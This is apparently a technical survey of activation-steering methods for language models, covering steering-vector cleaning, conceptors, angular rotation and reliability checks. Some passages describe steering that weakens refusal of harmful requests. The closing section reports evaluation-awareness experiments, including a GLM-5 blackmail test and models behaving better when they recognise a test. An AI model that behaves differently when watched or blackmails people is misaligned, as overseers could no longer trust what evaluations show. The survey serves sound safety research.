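| Vector | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 45.6% |
| Irrelevant features subtracted | 49.2% |
| Missing features added | 52.8% |
| Both | 56.4% |

Cleaning the vector raised the success rate by 3.6 percentage points, or 9 more successes in 250 responses. Adding missing features raised it by twice as much. If more than 90% of the features in a vector really were harmful, subtracting them should have helped more. Most of them may have had little effect on the output. If so, the vectors' main weakness was that they left out parts of the concept.

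The subtraction is also imprecise, because the size of each irrelevant feature in v_noise depends on how active the feature is on the positive texts, not on how much it contributes to the steering vector. A feature with an average activity of 10.0 on the positive texts and 9.9 on the negative ones contributes almost nothing to the difference of means, but v_noise contains a lot of it. Subtracting v_noise can then push the model away from that feature instead of cancelling its effect.

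The descriptions can mislead too. For a vector that makes a model prefer immediate rewards, GPT-4o-mini kept features for urgency and temptation but rejected one for numeric values. Rejecting it may be right, since many kinds of text contain numbers. But choosing between a small reward now and a larger one later often means comparing two numbers, so the feature might be part of how the model makes the choice, and the description alone can't show whether it is.

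### Splitting a vector into several concepts

Ordinary sparse autoencoders are trained on activations, not on the differences between them. *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* gives two reasons why applying one directly to a steering vector is misleading. First, a steering vector is unlike the activations the autoencoder was trained on. Second, the vector may reduce some feature, which requires a negative value, but feature activities in a standard sparse autoencoder can't be negative.

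Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, avoid the first problem by training an autoencoder on the differences themselves. They match each token's activation in the positive texts with the most similar activation in a batch of negative texts and subtract one from the other, which produces a large collection of small steering vectors. The autoencoder has only 16 features and learns to reproduce each vector using about four of them. To find out what a feature represents, they steer the model along its direction and have another language model describe how the text changed. They keep the directions that have a clear, relevant and distinct effect.

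They applied the method to two datasets in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at two layers in each model. One dataset contrasts answers to medical research questions with general instructions, and the other contrasts unsafe responses with safe ones. In Qwen's later layer, the medical vector split into parts about cell signalling, treatment, research findings and disease. The unsplit vector introduced a much wider mix of ideas, from mouse experiments to the fuel consumption of heavy traffic.

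To measure this, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the model on 128 instructions and had a language model name the main concept that steering added to each response. They defined consistency as the average similarity between these names. Across eight combinations of dataset, model and layer, the unsplit vector's consistency ranged from 0.14 to 0.50, and the average for its components ranged from 0.29 to 0.55. The components were more consistent in seven of the eight combinations.

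Selection explains part of this advantage. When the researchers replaced the 16 learned directions with 16 randomly chosen differences and applied the same selection, the survivors were also usually more consistent than the unsplit vector. But only 13 random directions survived, compared with 36 from the autoencoder, and they were less consistent than the autoencoder's in six of the seven combinations where any survived.

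The test measures whether a component has the same effect on every prompt, not whether removing it improves the vector. In a second experiment, removing a component that worked against the rest of a vector increased the intended effect at the earlier layer of both models but hardly changed it at the later one.

The split is itself poorly determined. Changing the random seed produced similar but not identical concepts, and a different number of them. Increasing the number of features from 16 to 128 raised the number of usable components in one setting from 7 to 33. Replacing the autoencoder with singular value decomposition gave components that were about as consistent but often meant something else. For the unsafe vector at Llama's later layer, the autoencoder gave disruption, manipulation, hacking and explosives, while singular value decomposition gave only the word "online". Hiramatsu and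 colleagues therefore don't claim that their split is the correct one. The split gives an operator more specific vectors to choose from, but doesn't establish that the model represents the concept in those parts.

### What counts as unwanted

Suppose a vector for honesty contains a component that makes the model admit uncertainty. Contrastive covariance steering would probably remove it if the comparison concepts included caution or modesty. Zhao and colleagues' method would amplify it if the honest texts admitted uncertainty more often. The result of Wang, Wu and colleagues' method would depend on whether GPT-4o-mini treats admitting uncertainty as part of honesty. Hiramatsu and colleagues' method might list the component separately and let the researcher decide whether to keep it.

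The activations would be the same in all four cases. They show that the component is present, but not whether it is a facet of honesty or a confound, because that depends on what the operator means by honesty. Every cleaning method therefore relies on somebody specifying what is unwanted, or on an assumption about it. The oracle in the planted-topic experiment did best because the researchers knew what they had planted, and an operator with ordinary data doesn't have that information.

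*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a vector for controlling a model's reasoning that also carries information about the question, such as its difficulty or its branch of mathematics. To remove this information, the method records activations while the model reads only the questions, finds the main directions among them, and projects those directions out of the vector. The paper calls this a heuristic and explicitly assumes that the reasoning signal barely overlaps with these directions. If a model reasons differently about hard questions, the assumption may fail, and the projection would remove part of the reasoning signal along with the information about difficulty.

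An experiment in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) shows how costly such an overlap can be. It starts with steering vectors computed from activations on finished answers. These vectors contain a component that the paper links to carrying out an instruction, as opposed to merely having the result on the page. Projecting that component out lowered the average steering success in all three models:

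| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.281 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.119 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.193 | 0.123 |

The researchers removed the component to test whether the vectors depended on it. Someone who removed it because they mistook it for a confound would have lost between a quarter and a third of the effect in Gemma and Llama, and slightly more in Qwen. The cleaned vector would have had a cosine of exactly zero with the supposed confound, so the cleaning would have looked successful in a geometric check.

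## Does steering a whole subspace work better?

When the data determine a plane but not a direction within it, steering with the whole plane avoids an arbitrary choice of direction. The best-developed method of this kind is stable in cases where a single vector isn't, but it can lose control over which way it steers the model. Several other methods find a subspace but still steer with a single vector from it.

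### How a conceptor works

Conceptors are matrices that keep or dampen each direction. Herbert Jaeger introduced them to control recurrent neural networks. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) first used them to steer language models, and *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) developed the version described here.

The researcher collects N activations and computes R, the average of xxᵀ over them. R resembles a covariance matrix, except that she doesn't subtract the mean first. The conceptor is

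C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Here α is a setting called the aperture, not the steering strength. C has the same eigenvectors as R, and it multiplies an activation's component along each of them by a gate

γ = σ / (σ + α⁻²)

where σ is the eigenvalue of R for that direction. The gate is close to 1 if σ is much larger than α⁻² and close to 0 if it is much smaller. For the three eigenvalues 1.00, 0.95 and 0.01, the gates are:

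| Eigenvalue | α⁻² = 1 | α⁻² = 0.1 | α⁻² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

With α⁻² = 0.1, the conceptor C scales the first two directions by almost the same factor, so it barely changes if sampling noise rotates them within the plane they span. A covariance error of 0.05 between them rotates the leading eigenvector by 32 degrees but changes no entry of C by more than 0.005.

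This stability holds more generally. If R̂ is the estimate of R and Ĉ is the conceptor computed from it, then

‖Ĉ − C‖ ≤ α² ‖R̂ − R‖

This bound depends on the aperture rather than on an eigengap, as the Davis–Kahan bound on eigenvectors does. The guarantee weakens as the aperture grows and the conceptor lets through directions with small eigenvalues.

There are two ways to apply C. Replacement swaps the activation h for βCh, where β is the steering strength. Interpolation gives (1 − β)h + βCh. With β = 0.6 and α⁻² = 0.1, interpolation leaves the components along the first two directions at about 95% of their size and shrinks the third to 45%. It never makes a component larger, but the model's rescaling then gives the components that shrank least a greater share of the activation.

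### Which way does a conceptor push?

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues build each conceptor from the pooled activations of both poles of a concept, such as positive and negative sentences for sentiment. For sentiment in two Gemma 2 models, the ten leading directions of the pooled activations contained at least 95% of the mean difference between the poles, while the ten leading directions of either pole alone contained about 10%. The gap was smaller for political leaning and in Qwen-2.5-3B.

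They conclude that a conceptor can achieve any effect that adding a vector can, but this doesn't follow, because a subspace can contain a direction without the method pushing along it. Suppose ordinary text has the average activation (10, 0), positive text has (10, 1) and negative text has (10, −1). Pooling the positive and negative text gives R the eigenvalues 100 and 1 along the two axes. With α⁻² = 0.1, the conceptor turns the negative activation (10, −1) into about (9.99, −0.91), which is still negative. Adding the mean difference, (0, 2), turns it into (10, 1), which is positive. No aperture and no positive β would let the conceptor do the same, because it multiplies each component by a factor that is never negative, which can't change the component's sign.

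A conceptor built only from the positive text instead keeps the direction (10, 1) and suppresses everything perpendicular to it, so it turns (10, −1) into about (9.8, 0.98). It moves activations toward the positive pole because R includes the ordinary average, which fixes the sign. The example also explains the difference between 95% and 10%. The direction (10, 1) holds only 1% of the mean difference, while the pooled data vary along the mean difference because the poles lie on either side of the ordinary average.

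Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues confirm in an appendix that their method doesn't specifically steer toward positive or negative sentiment. They want it to strengthen sentiment in general. They compare it with ordinary difference-of-means vectors in Gemma-2-2B, using the share of prompts on which steering beats the unsteered model as the score. For a negative prompt, beating the unsteered model evidently means producing a more negative response.

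| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptor from both poles | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Positive mean minus negative mean | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Negative mean minus positive mean | 0.21 | 0.72 |

They describe the conceptor as balanced, but it won slightly less than half the time on negative prompts. The pooled data may have leaned towards the positive pole, which would tilt the eigenvectors that way. Whatever the cause, an operator who wants a cheerful reply to a gloomy message is better off with a signed vector.

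The political conceptor also seems to amplify whatever lean the model already has. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B 300 multiple-choice questions, each with a left-leaning option, a right-leaning option and two neutral ones. The unsteered model chose the left-leaning option 70% of the time and the right-leaning one 22% of the time. With the conceptor, it chose left 84% of the time, right 16% of the time and never a neutral option. When the prompt began by telling the model that it was a Republican, the conceptor raised the left-leaning share from 50% to 54% and the right-leaning share from 44% to 46%.

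An operator trained on the target alone can recover a preferred direction. Postmus and Abreu built one conceptor for each simple task, such as naming a country's capital, from prompts demonstrating that task. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, the conceptor got 82% of capitals right, compared with 32% for adding the average activation from the same prompts. Subtracting a general average from that vector raised the vector's score to 64%, so much of the original gap came from a poorly chosen vector.

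Another option is to subtract what the operator doesn't want. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) does this in models that control robots, by removing a subspace associated with failed attempts from one associated with successful attempts. This consistently worked better than using the success subspace alone, and adding a single mean-difference vector gave only part of the gain. These results are good evidence that several dimensions can matter for control, although success at a robot's task is very different from a property of text.

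### How much better do conceptors steer?

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues built conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression from 100 contrastive pairs each, and steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B one layer at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, the conceptors won on 70% to 82% of prompts at most layers, while two additive methods stayed between about 50% and 62%.

The comparison favours conceptors, because the researchers tried 63 combinations of aperture, strength and mode for each conceptor at every layer, but only four strengths for each additive method. They then chose the best setting using the same 50 prompts on which they reported results. If no setting had any effect and the settings were independent, the best of 63 would win on about 66% of prompts on average, and the best of four on about 57%. Real settings resemble one another, so the true bias is probably smaller, but it could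 account for much of the gap.

A larger test with 500 new prompts gives a better idea of the advantage:

| Model and concept | Conceptor | Adding the concept's average activation | Adding its difference from neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B, political leaning | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B, depression | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, sentiment | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
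| Gemma-2-9B, political leaning | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-9B, depression | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The advantage is large for sentiment but only a few points for most of the other concepts, and each win ratio has a standard error of about two points.

Unlike the usual difference of means, both additive methods average activations over positive and negative text, so any part that distinguishes the two largely cancels. That suits the goal of strengthening sentiment in general, but the table provides little evidence on whether conceptors beat a signed vector at moving text towards one pole.

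Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also report that conceptors produce degenerate outputs in far fewer settings, 13% compared with 58%. A setting counts as degenerate if its average response is more than twice as long as the unsteered one, which usually means the model is repeating itself. The 13% is for interpolation, the gentler way of applying a conceptor, and the 58% is for adding the average activation, the cruder of the two additive methods. Replacement was degenerate in 38% of settings, and adding the difference from neutral text in 30%.

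Interpolation is safer partly because it often has a weaker effect. In Gemma-2-2B, its median win ratio was 0.40 for sentiment and 0.38 for political leaning, compared with 0.52 and 0.50 for replacement. At its best settings, it nearly matched replacement on sentiment (0.80 compared with 0.82), so an operator who can search for a good setting may get most of the effect with less risk.

Counting overlong responses also misses other side effects. When asked what it loves most about its family, the unsteered Gemma replied that it is a language model and has no family, but with the sentiment conceptor it replied that its family is always there for it. When a user said that a trial was rigged, the unsteered model listed the kinds of evidence the user could offer. With the political conceptor, it asserted that people had threatened witnesses and coerced confessions, though the user hadn't described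 the trial. Both steered replies are fluent, and the paper presents them as examples of successful steering.

### Combining concepts

Conceptors have a further use that doesn't depend on beating a single vector. An operator can combine them with versions of NOT, AND and OR, without going back to the training data. If two conceptors share an eigenvector and have gates a and b along it, the combined gates are

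NOT a = 1 − a

a AND b = 1 / (1/a + 1/b − 1)

Suppose an operator wants to keep concept A but suppress concept B. A direction with a gate of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B gets a combined gate of 0.82, while a direction with a gate of 0.9 for both gets 0.10. The combined conceptor therefore keeps the directions specific to A and removes those the two concepts share.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested this with opinions on abortion and LGBTQ rights, whose subspaces overlap substantially. They gave Gemma-2-2B questions with four possible answers: one expressing both concepts, one expressing only the abortion concept, one expressing only the LGBTQ concept, and one neutral. Keeping the abortion concept while suppressing the LGBTQ concept raised the probability of the abortion-only answer from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only answer from 0.31 to 0.22.

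AND needs concepts that share structure. For sentiment and political leaning, whose subspaces barely overlap, AND raised the probability of the answer expressing both from 0.26 to 0.32, but the model didn't choose that answer more often.

These shifts are modest, and they aren't compared with the obvious alternative of subtracting from the steering vector for A its projection onto the vector for B. That would also keep A while suppressing B, so it's unclear how much the extra dimensions contribute.

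### Rotating within a plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, use just two dimensions and rotate activations within them, which gives the operator control over the direction. Let b₁ and b₂ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the plane, and let p be the part of the activation h that lies in it. The steered activation is

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖ (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The operator sets the angle θ. If p is (3, 4), its length is 5, so an angle of 0 degrees turns it into (5, 0) and an angle of 180 degrees turns it into (−5, 0). The activation's total length and the part of it outside the plane stay the same. This makes it harder to push the model too far but also limits the effect, because the activation can't move by more than twice the length of p. If a prompt's activation has almost no component in the plane, no angle will have much effect.

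For refusal, Vu and Nguyen compute a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests at two points in every layer. They use the vector most similar to the others as the first axis, b₁. For the second axis, they take the first principal component of all these vectors and remove its overlap with b₁.

The experiment covered six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each tested at every 10 degrees around the circle. Each model had an arc of angles where it refused most harmful requests and an opposite arc where it answered more of them, though the effect was weak in Gemma-2-9B. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models, so the choice of plane matters.

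It is less clear that the second dimension does. If refusal depended only on b₁, an angle of 100 degrees should have the same effect as −100 degrees, because both have the same cosine. Comparing such pairs would show whether b₂ represents another facet of refusal. The paper's sample responses come from angles of 20, 100, 200 and 300 degrees. No two of these have the same cosine, so differences along b₁ could explain why the responses differ.

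The second axis may also be poorly determined or irrelevant. Vu and Nguyen attribute differences between the layers' vectors to how well each approximates the true direction. A principal component of those vectors could therefore mainly describe estimation error, or changes in the representation from layer to layer. They acknowledge that their heuristic for choosing the plane might not work as well for other behaviours.

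Rotation also has side effects. In the two 3-billion-parameter models, rotating every activation often made the text incoherent across a wide range of angles. Rotating only activations with a positive component along b₁ largely fixed this. This version mostly preserved scores on six short benchmarks, but Qwen2.5-3B's scores dropped at angles between about 160 and 280 degrees.

Angular steering did poorly when other researchers compared it with difference of means. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests both on seven emotions, scoring from 0 to 100 how strongly the text expresses the emotion, subject to limits on the loss of fluency and relevance:

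| Emotion score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 16.5 | 19.7 | 23.2 |
| Angular steering | 18.1 | 22.3 | 27.2 |
| Difference of means | 58.6 | 61.9 | 78.9 |

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* introduces a rival method and tunes only the angle of the rotation, so rotation might have done better in another plane. The comparison is unlikely to have favoured difference of means, however, since that was also a competitor. A rotation can move an activation only so far, which may partly explain the result. The activation for a prompt about grocery shopping probably has little emotion for a rotation to act on, whereas a harmful request already has a large component along the refusal direction.

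### A different vector for each prompt

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, proposed an early way to use several dimensions without losing the sign. They keep all the pair differences and weight them by how similar each training example is to the current prompt:

v(x) = Σ s(x, xᵢ) (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here, s measures the similarity between the prompt x and the training text xᵢ, using a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. The sum amounts to multiplying the prompt's sentence vector by one fixed matrix, which gives the method its name, steering matrix.

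The pair differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a mean of (2, 0). If a prompt has similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the two examples, the steering matrix gives (2, 0.8) instead. This helps if the second coordinate is a facet of the concept that matters for prompts like this one. If that coordinate represents the topic of the training example, the matrix keeps a confound that averaging cancels.

The evidence for a benefit was slight. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA chose the right answer 25.7% of the time without steering, 28.8% with the mean difference and 29.5% with the steering matrix. The matrix's gain over the mean difference amounts to about six of the test's 817 questions. The matrix also moved the model's next-token probabilities further from the unsteered model's, with a divergence of 0.41 compared with 0.27 for the mean difference.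 The researchers called the experiment a proof of concept.

### Subspaces that become one vector again

Other methods estimate more than one direction but still steer with a single vector. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) represented each concept as a normal distribution of vectors, which they called a Gaussian concept subspace. For each of 16 concepts, they trained 1,000 linear probes on random samples from 10,000 texts. They computed the mean and variance of each coordinate across the probes, then drew new vectors from a normal distribution with those means and variances.

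The name is misleading, because the spread among the probes comes from resampling the same data. That spread reflects uncertainty about one direction, not different facets of a concept, and it should shrink as each probe gets more examples. The method also treats the coordinates as independent, so it can't show that errors lie mainly in a particular plane.

To steer, the researchers averaged the vectors they had sampled, which gives a vector close to the mean of the probes. They used this average to make Llama-2-7B's angry film reviews more joyful. The highest joyfulness rating was 2.98 with the average, 3.02 with a single probe trained on all the data, and 1.80 with difference of means.

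They argued that the average was more robust and kept the text more coherent. But they also tested averages over wider parts of the distribution, up to five standard deviations from the mean. Averages of so many symmetrically distributed vectors should be almost identical, yet their highest ratings ranged from 2.46 to 2.98. Differences of that size may be noise in the generated text or its ratings. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the distribution to one well-trained probe.

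Recursive feature machines start from a nonlinear predictor f of the concept. They measure how the prediction changes with the activation, using the matrix

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

where ∇f(hᵢ) is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest at activation hᵢ. The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions that affect the prediction most. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, can use several of them per layer to detect a concept, but they steer by adding only one vector at each layer. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also builds its steering vector from the leading eigenvector alone. If the two largest eigenvalues of M are close, this vector is as unstable as any other leading eigenvector.

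### The costs of more dimensions

A conceptor is a matrix, so it contains many more numbers than a vector. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, it takes up 67 megabytes, according to Postmus and Abreu. An operator who leaves it switched on can merge it with the model's weights, so it needn't slow down text generation. A conceptor also needs more examples to estimate well than a mean does, and its aperture is another setting to tune.

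Methods that let the operator choose a vector within a subspace have a similar problem. Trying five strengths along one direction takes five tests, but trying every combination along each of five directions takes 3,125. With so many combinations and a small set of test prompts, some will look good by chance.

A larger subspace can also include more unrelated content. At an aperture of 10, the gates of the sentiment conceptor in Gemma-2-2B add up to about 196. The conceptor came from 200 sentences, which can span at most 200 of the model's 2,304 dimensions. It therefore keeps almost all the differences between those sentences, including topic and grammar, and suppresses nearly everything else. A new set of 200 sentences would probably give a noticeably different subspace, even if its leading directions were the same.

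Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues count the extra stylistic and contextual dimensions as an advantage over a single vector, but these dimensions help only if they belong to the concept. The gates depend only on eigenvalues, so a facet of the concept, an inert direction and a confound with equal eigenvalues get the same gate. A smaller aperture removes weak directions first, so it can remove an important facet of the concept before it removes a topic that varies a lot from sentence to sentence.

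Whether the extra dimensions are worth these drawbacks depends on the behaviour. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that conceptors and additive methods performed about equally at layers where one direction dominated the activations. Wang and colleagues found that one dimension was enough to steer safety refusals, but even five didn't reliably control refusal in general contexts.

Using more dimensions can do harm even when the aim is to remove a concept from a steering vector. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) removes the part of a steering vector that lies in a refusal subspace, so that steering for another behaviour weakens the model's safeguards less. Removing a single refusal direction preserved the intended effect best and still made harmful requests less likely to succeed. Removing four or eight dimensions gave a worse trade-off between the two,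 possibly because the extra directions also carried part of the intended behaviour.

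## How can one tell that a direction is poorly determined?

Some of the evidence is in the contrastive pairs themselves and takes almost no computation to check. The average of the pair differences describes most of them if they point in similar directions, but if they point in many directions, it is short and may describe few of them. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that how closely the differences align predicts fairly well which behaviours a vector can steer.

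### Agreement among the pairs

Braun and colleagues tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars next week. For each behaviour, they computed a difference of means at layer 13 from 250 multiple-choice pairs and used it to steer the model on 500 new questions. They measured how far steering raised the logit of the answer that matched the behaviour relative to the other answer.

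Steering moved the logits the wrong way on about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least. Tan, Chanin and colleagues had already reported in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) that the effect varies widely between inputs, partly because of spurious biases.

Braun and colleagues measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between each pair difference and the steering vector. The average was 0.48 for the six most steerable behaviours and 0.19 for the six least steerable. Across all 36 behaviours, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average effect of steering and −0.78 with the share of questions on which steering moved the model the wrong way.

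The second correlation is better evidence about direction, because a steering vector's length matters less for whether an answer moves the right way. Pair differences that disagree cancel, which leaves a short vector, and the researchers didn't rescale the vectors. In Braun's longer thesis on the same data, the typical pair difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Some behaviours may therefore have looked hard to steer because their vectors were short.

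Low agreement doesn't prove that the mean is wrong, either. Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept and the second represents the answer letter. If the matching answer is A in half the pairs and B in the other half, the differences might be (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their mean is (1, 0), which is exactly the concept direction, even though each difference has a cosine of only 0.45 with it.

Braun and colleagues also measured how well the vector separates the positive activations from the negative ones:

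d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the two groups' average positions along the vector, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. A larger d′ went with larger effects and fewer wrong-way shifts. But d′ had a rank correlation of 0.71 with agreement, so the two predictors provide largely the same information.

Braun then tried directions chosen to separate the groups as well as possible. These completely separated the groups even for the least steerable behaviours, as expected with 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions.

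### How many pairs are enough?

Vectors for the more steerable behaviours also settled faster as Braun added pairs. The thesis presents this as a plot, without a correlation coefficient, and it follows almost automatically from agreement. Let S be the squared length of the true mean difference divided by the total variance of the pair differences. Two vectors from separate sets of n pairs share the true mean difference but have unrelated errors, so their cosine is typically

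r ≈ nS / (1 + nS)

An agreement of 0.48 corresponds to an S of about 0.29, and an agreement of 0.19 to about 0.033. The most steerable group would need about 30 pairs in each set to reach a cosine of 0.9, and the least steerable would need about 270.

The same formula gives a cheap test for any difference of means. Split the pairs at random into two halves, compute a vector from each, and take their cosine, r. The vector from all the pairs then has a cosine of roughly

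√(2r / (1 + r))

with the direction that unlimited data of the same kind would give. If r is 0.4, this is 0.76, so the full vector is still about 41 degrees off. If r is 0.8, it is 0.94. Repeating the split shows how much r depends on luck. The formula doesn't apply to principal components or probes, whose errors behave differently.

### Newer models

Results from one old model, Llama 2 (2023), might not hold for others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that results varied substantially, so unreliable steering is not limited to Llama 2.

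A more direct test comes from Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, and six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Braun's agreement measure had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.82 with steerability, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio did about as well or slightly better, at 0.69 to 0.82:

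SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of positives + total variance of negatives)

Here μ is the difference of means. This ratio equals S when the positive and negative activations vary independently of each other.

The correlation for the ratio was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai removed differences between datasets, so the ratio may also help to choose a layer. The rank correlation fell to 0.56, which suggests that the ratio orders cases in the middle less well. An estimate of how many dimensions the pair differences occupy predicted poorly, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.39.

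They define steerability as the change in the answer's logits per unit of steering strength. If they left the vectors at their original lengths, as is usual with this method, longer vectors had an advantage here too. They didn't test free-form text.

They also built artificial activations in which the true direction was known. Both measures had rank correlations of about 0.9 with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction. However, the other features in those activations were random noise. In real data, a confound can differ consistently between the positive and negative texts, and it would raise agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio just as the concept does.

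### Seven prompts, seven directions

Braun's comparison of prompts illustrates that problem. The pairs described so far end with an answer filled in. Braun and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, adding five example questions with answers, and leaving out the final answer. They combined these options into seven types of prompt.

Vectors for the same behaviour had average cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 across prompt types. All seven types moved the answers in the intended direction on average, and none was consistently best, but the largest average effect was about twice the smallest. For every type, the answers to between 29% and 43% of the questions moved the wrong way.

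Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type of prompt were usually easy to steer with the others, and many of the correlations between prompt types exceeded 0.8. The correlations on individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. Two vectors can therefore have similar average scores but be effective on different questions, which matters to an operator who cares about particular cases.

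Resampling would have revealed little of this disagreement. With 200 to 500 pairs, vectors from the same type of prompt had cosines above 0.99. The samples probably overlapped, which would raise their cosines, but by the formula above, vectors from fresh samples of 250 pairs would still have a cosine of about 0.89 for the least steerable group, far above 0.07.

Prompts with an instruction and no filled-in answer gave the most stable vectors. For most behaviours, 10 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector. Yet steering was hardly more reliable, probably because every positive text began with the same instruction. The instruction's wording would add the same component to every pair difference, and averaging over more pairs can't remove it.

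An operator should re-estimate the vector with new prompt wording as well as a new sample of pairs. If the vector stays similar with new pairs but changes with new wording, sampling noise isn't the main problem.

### Checks that need only activations

For a principal component, the next check is whether the eigengap is larger than chance would produce. Suppose the two largest true eigenvalues both equal λ and the data follow a normal distribution. The two sample eigenvalues will still differ, by an average of about

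2.5λ / √n

With 100 pairs, this is a quarter of λ. A first component with 20% more variance than the second is therefore not good evidence that a leading direction exists. A researcher who applies the Davis–Kahan bound can still wrongly infer one if she uses the sample gap instead of the true gap.

Comparing extraction methods takes only a little more work, but the result is harder to interpret. Two methods can disagree even with unlimited data, and they can agree because the same confound affects both.

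If single directions disagree between two halves of the data, the researcher can compare subspaces, as Nava and Wyart did. Let a₁, …, a_k be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace from one half, and b₁, …, b_k those from the other. The average squared cosine of the principal angles is

g = (1/k) Σ (aᵢ · bⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all k² combinations. Two random subspaces in d dimensions have an average g of k/d, or about 0.0005 for two planes in 4,096 dimensions.

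A high g means that the subspace is stable, not that it carries the concept. For principal components of pair differences, this limitation can be stated exactly. If the mean isn't subtracted first, swapping the positive and negative labels of any pair leaves the result unchanged, because Δ and −Δ have the same outer product:

(−Δ)(−Δ)ᵀ = ΔΔᵀ

Pairs with randomly assigned labels would give the same stable plane.

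### Steering with control vectors

The remaining checks take more compute because they require running the steered model. The simplest is to steer with random vectors of the same length, at the same layers and on the same prompts. If they change the behaviour as much as the real vector does, the real vector's direction probably isn't responsible for its effect.

One random vector isn't enough. Suppose m of N control vectors match or exceed the real effect. The chance of the real vector ranking that high, if it were just another control, is

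p = (m + 1) / (N + 1)

With 20 controls and no matches, p is 0.048. With one match, it is 0.095.

Random vectors are also an easy comparison to beat. In Raj's experiments, vectors computed from pairs with randomly swapped labels matched the real vector far more often than random vectors did, so they are a stricter test.

A perpendicular control tests the component on which two estimates disagree. The researcher subtracts from one estimate its projection onto the other, rescales the remainder to length 1 and steers with it alone. The result helps show whether this component is part of the concept, has no effect or has an unwanted one. But a component that seems to have no effect may still change something the researcher didn't measure, or have an effect at a higher steering strength.

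The check therefore includes measuring other behaviours. This part takes the most work, because each new vector needs many prompts and ratings. Forecasts of side effects can help decide what to measure first, but they miss most of the largest effects.

### Control vectors in safety evaluations

Developers have steered models to reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a scenario is a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. According to Hua, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations during post-training, and sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations became more active. Anthropic's researchers used such features, and contrastive pairs about whether a scenario was fictional or real, to steer the model to mention tests less often.

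*Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial guide to the system card of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a later version of this test. Steering against test awareness and related concepts made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The model may have refused more requests without steering because it recognised the tests, or the vectors may have weakened refusal directly. Control vectors are needed to distinguish these explanations.

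The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team tried such controls on GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, following Anthropic's method of steering at all layers at once. Smith summarises the results in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, which is marked as AI-generated, so its details deserve some caution. In the test, the model had a chance to commit blackmail. One control vector came from two sentences about a woman placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf.

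The shelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector built to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while under steering towards "top shelf" the model often wrote that it was in an evaluation and never blackmailed. Stronger steering didn't always have a larger effect.

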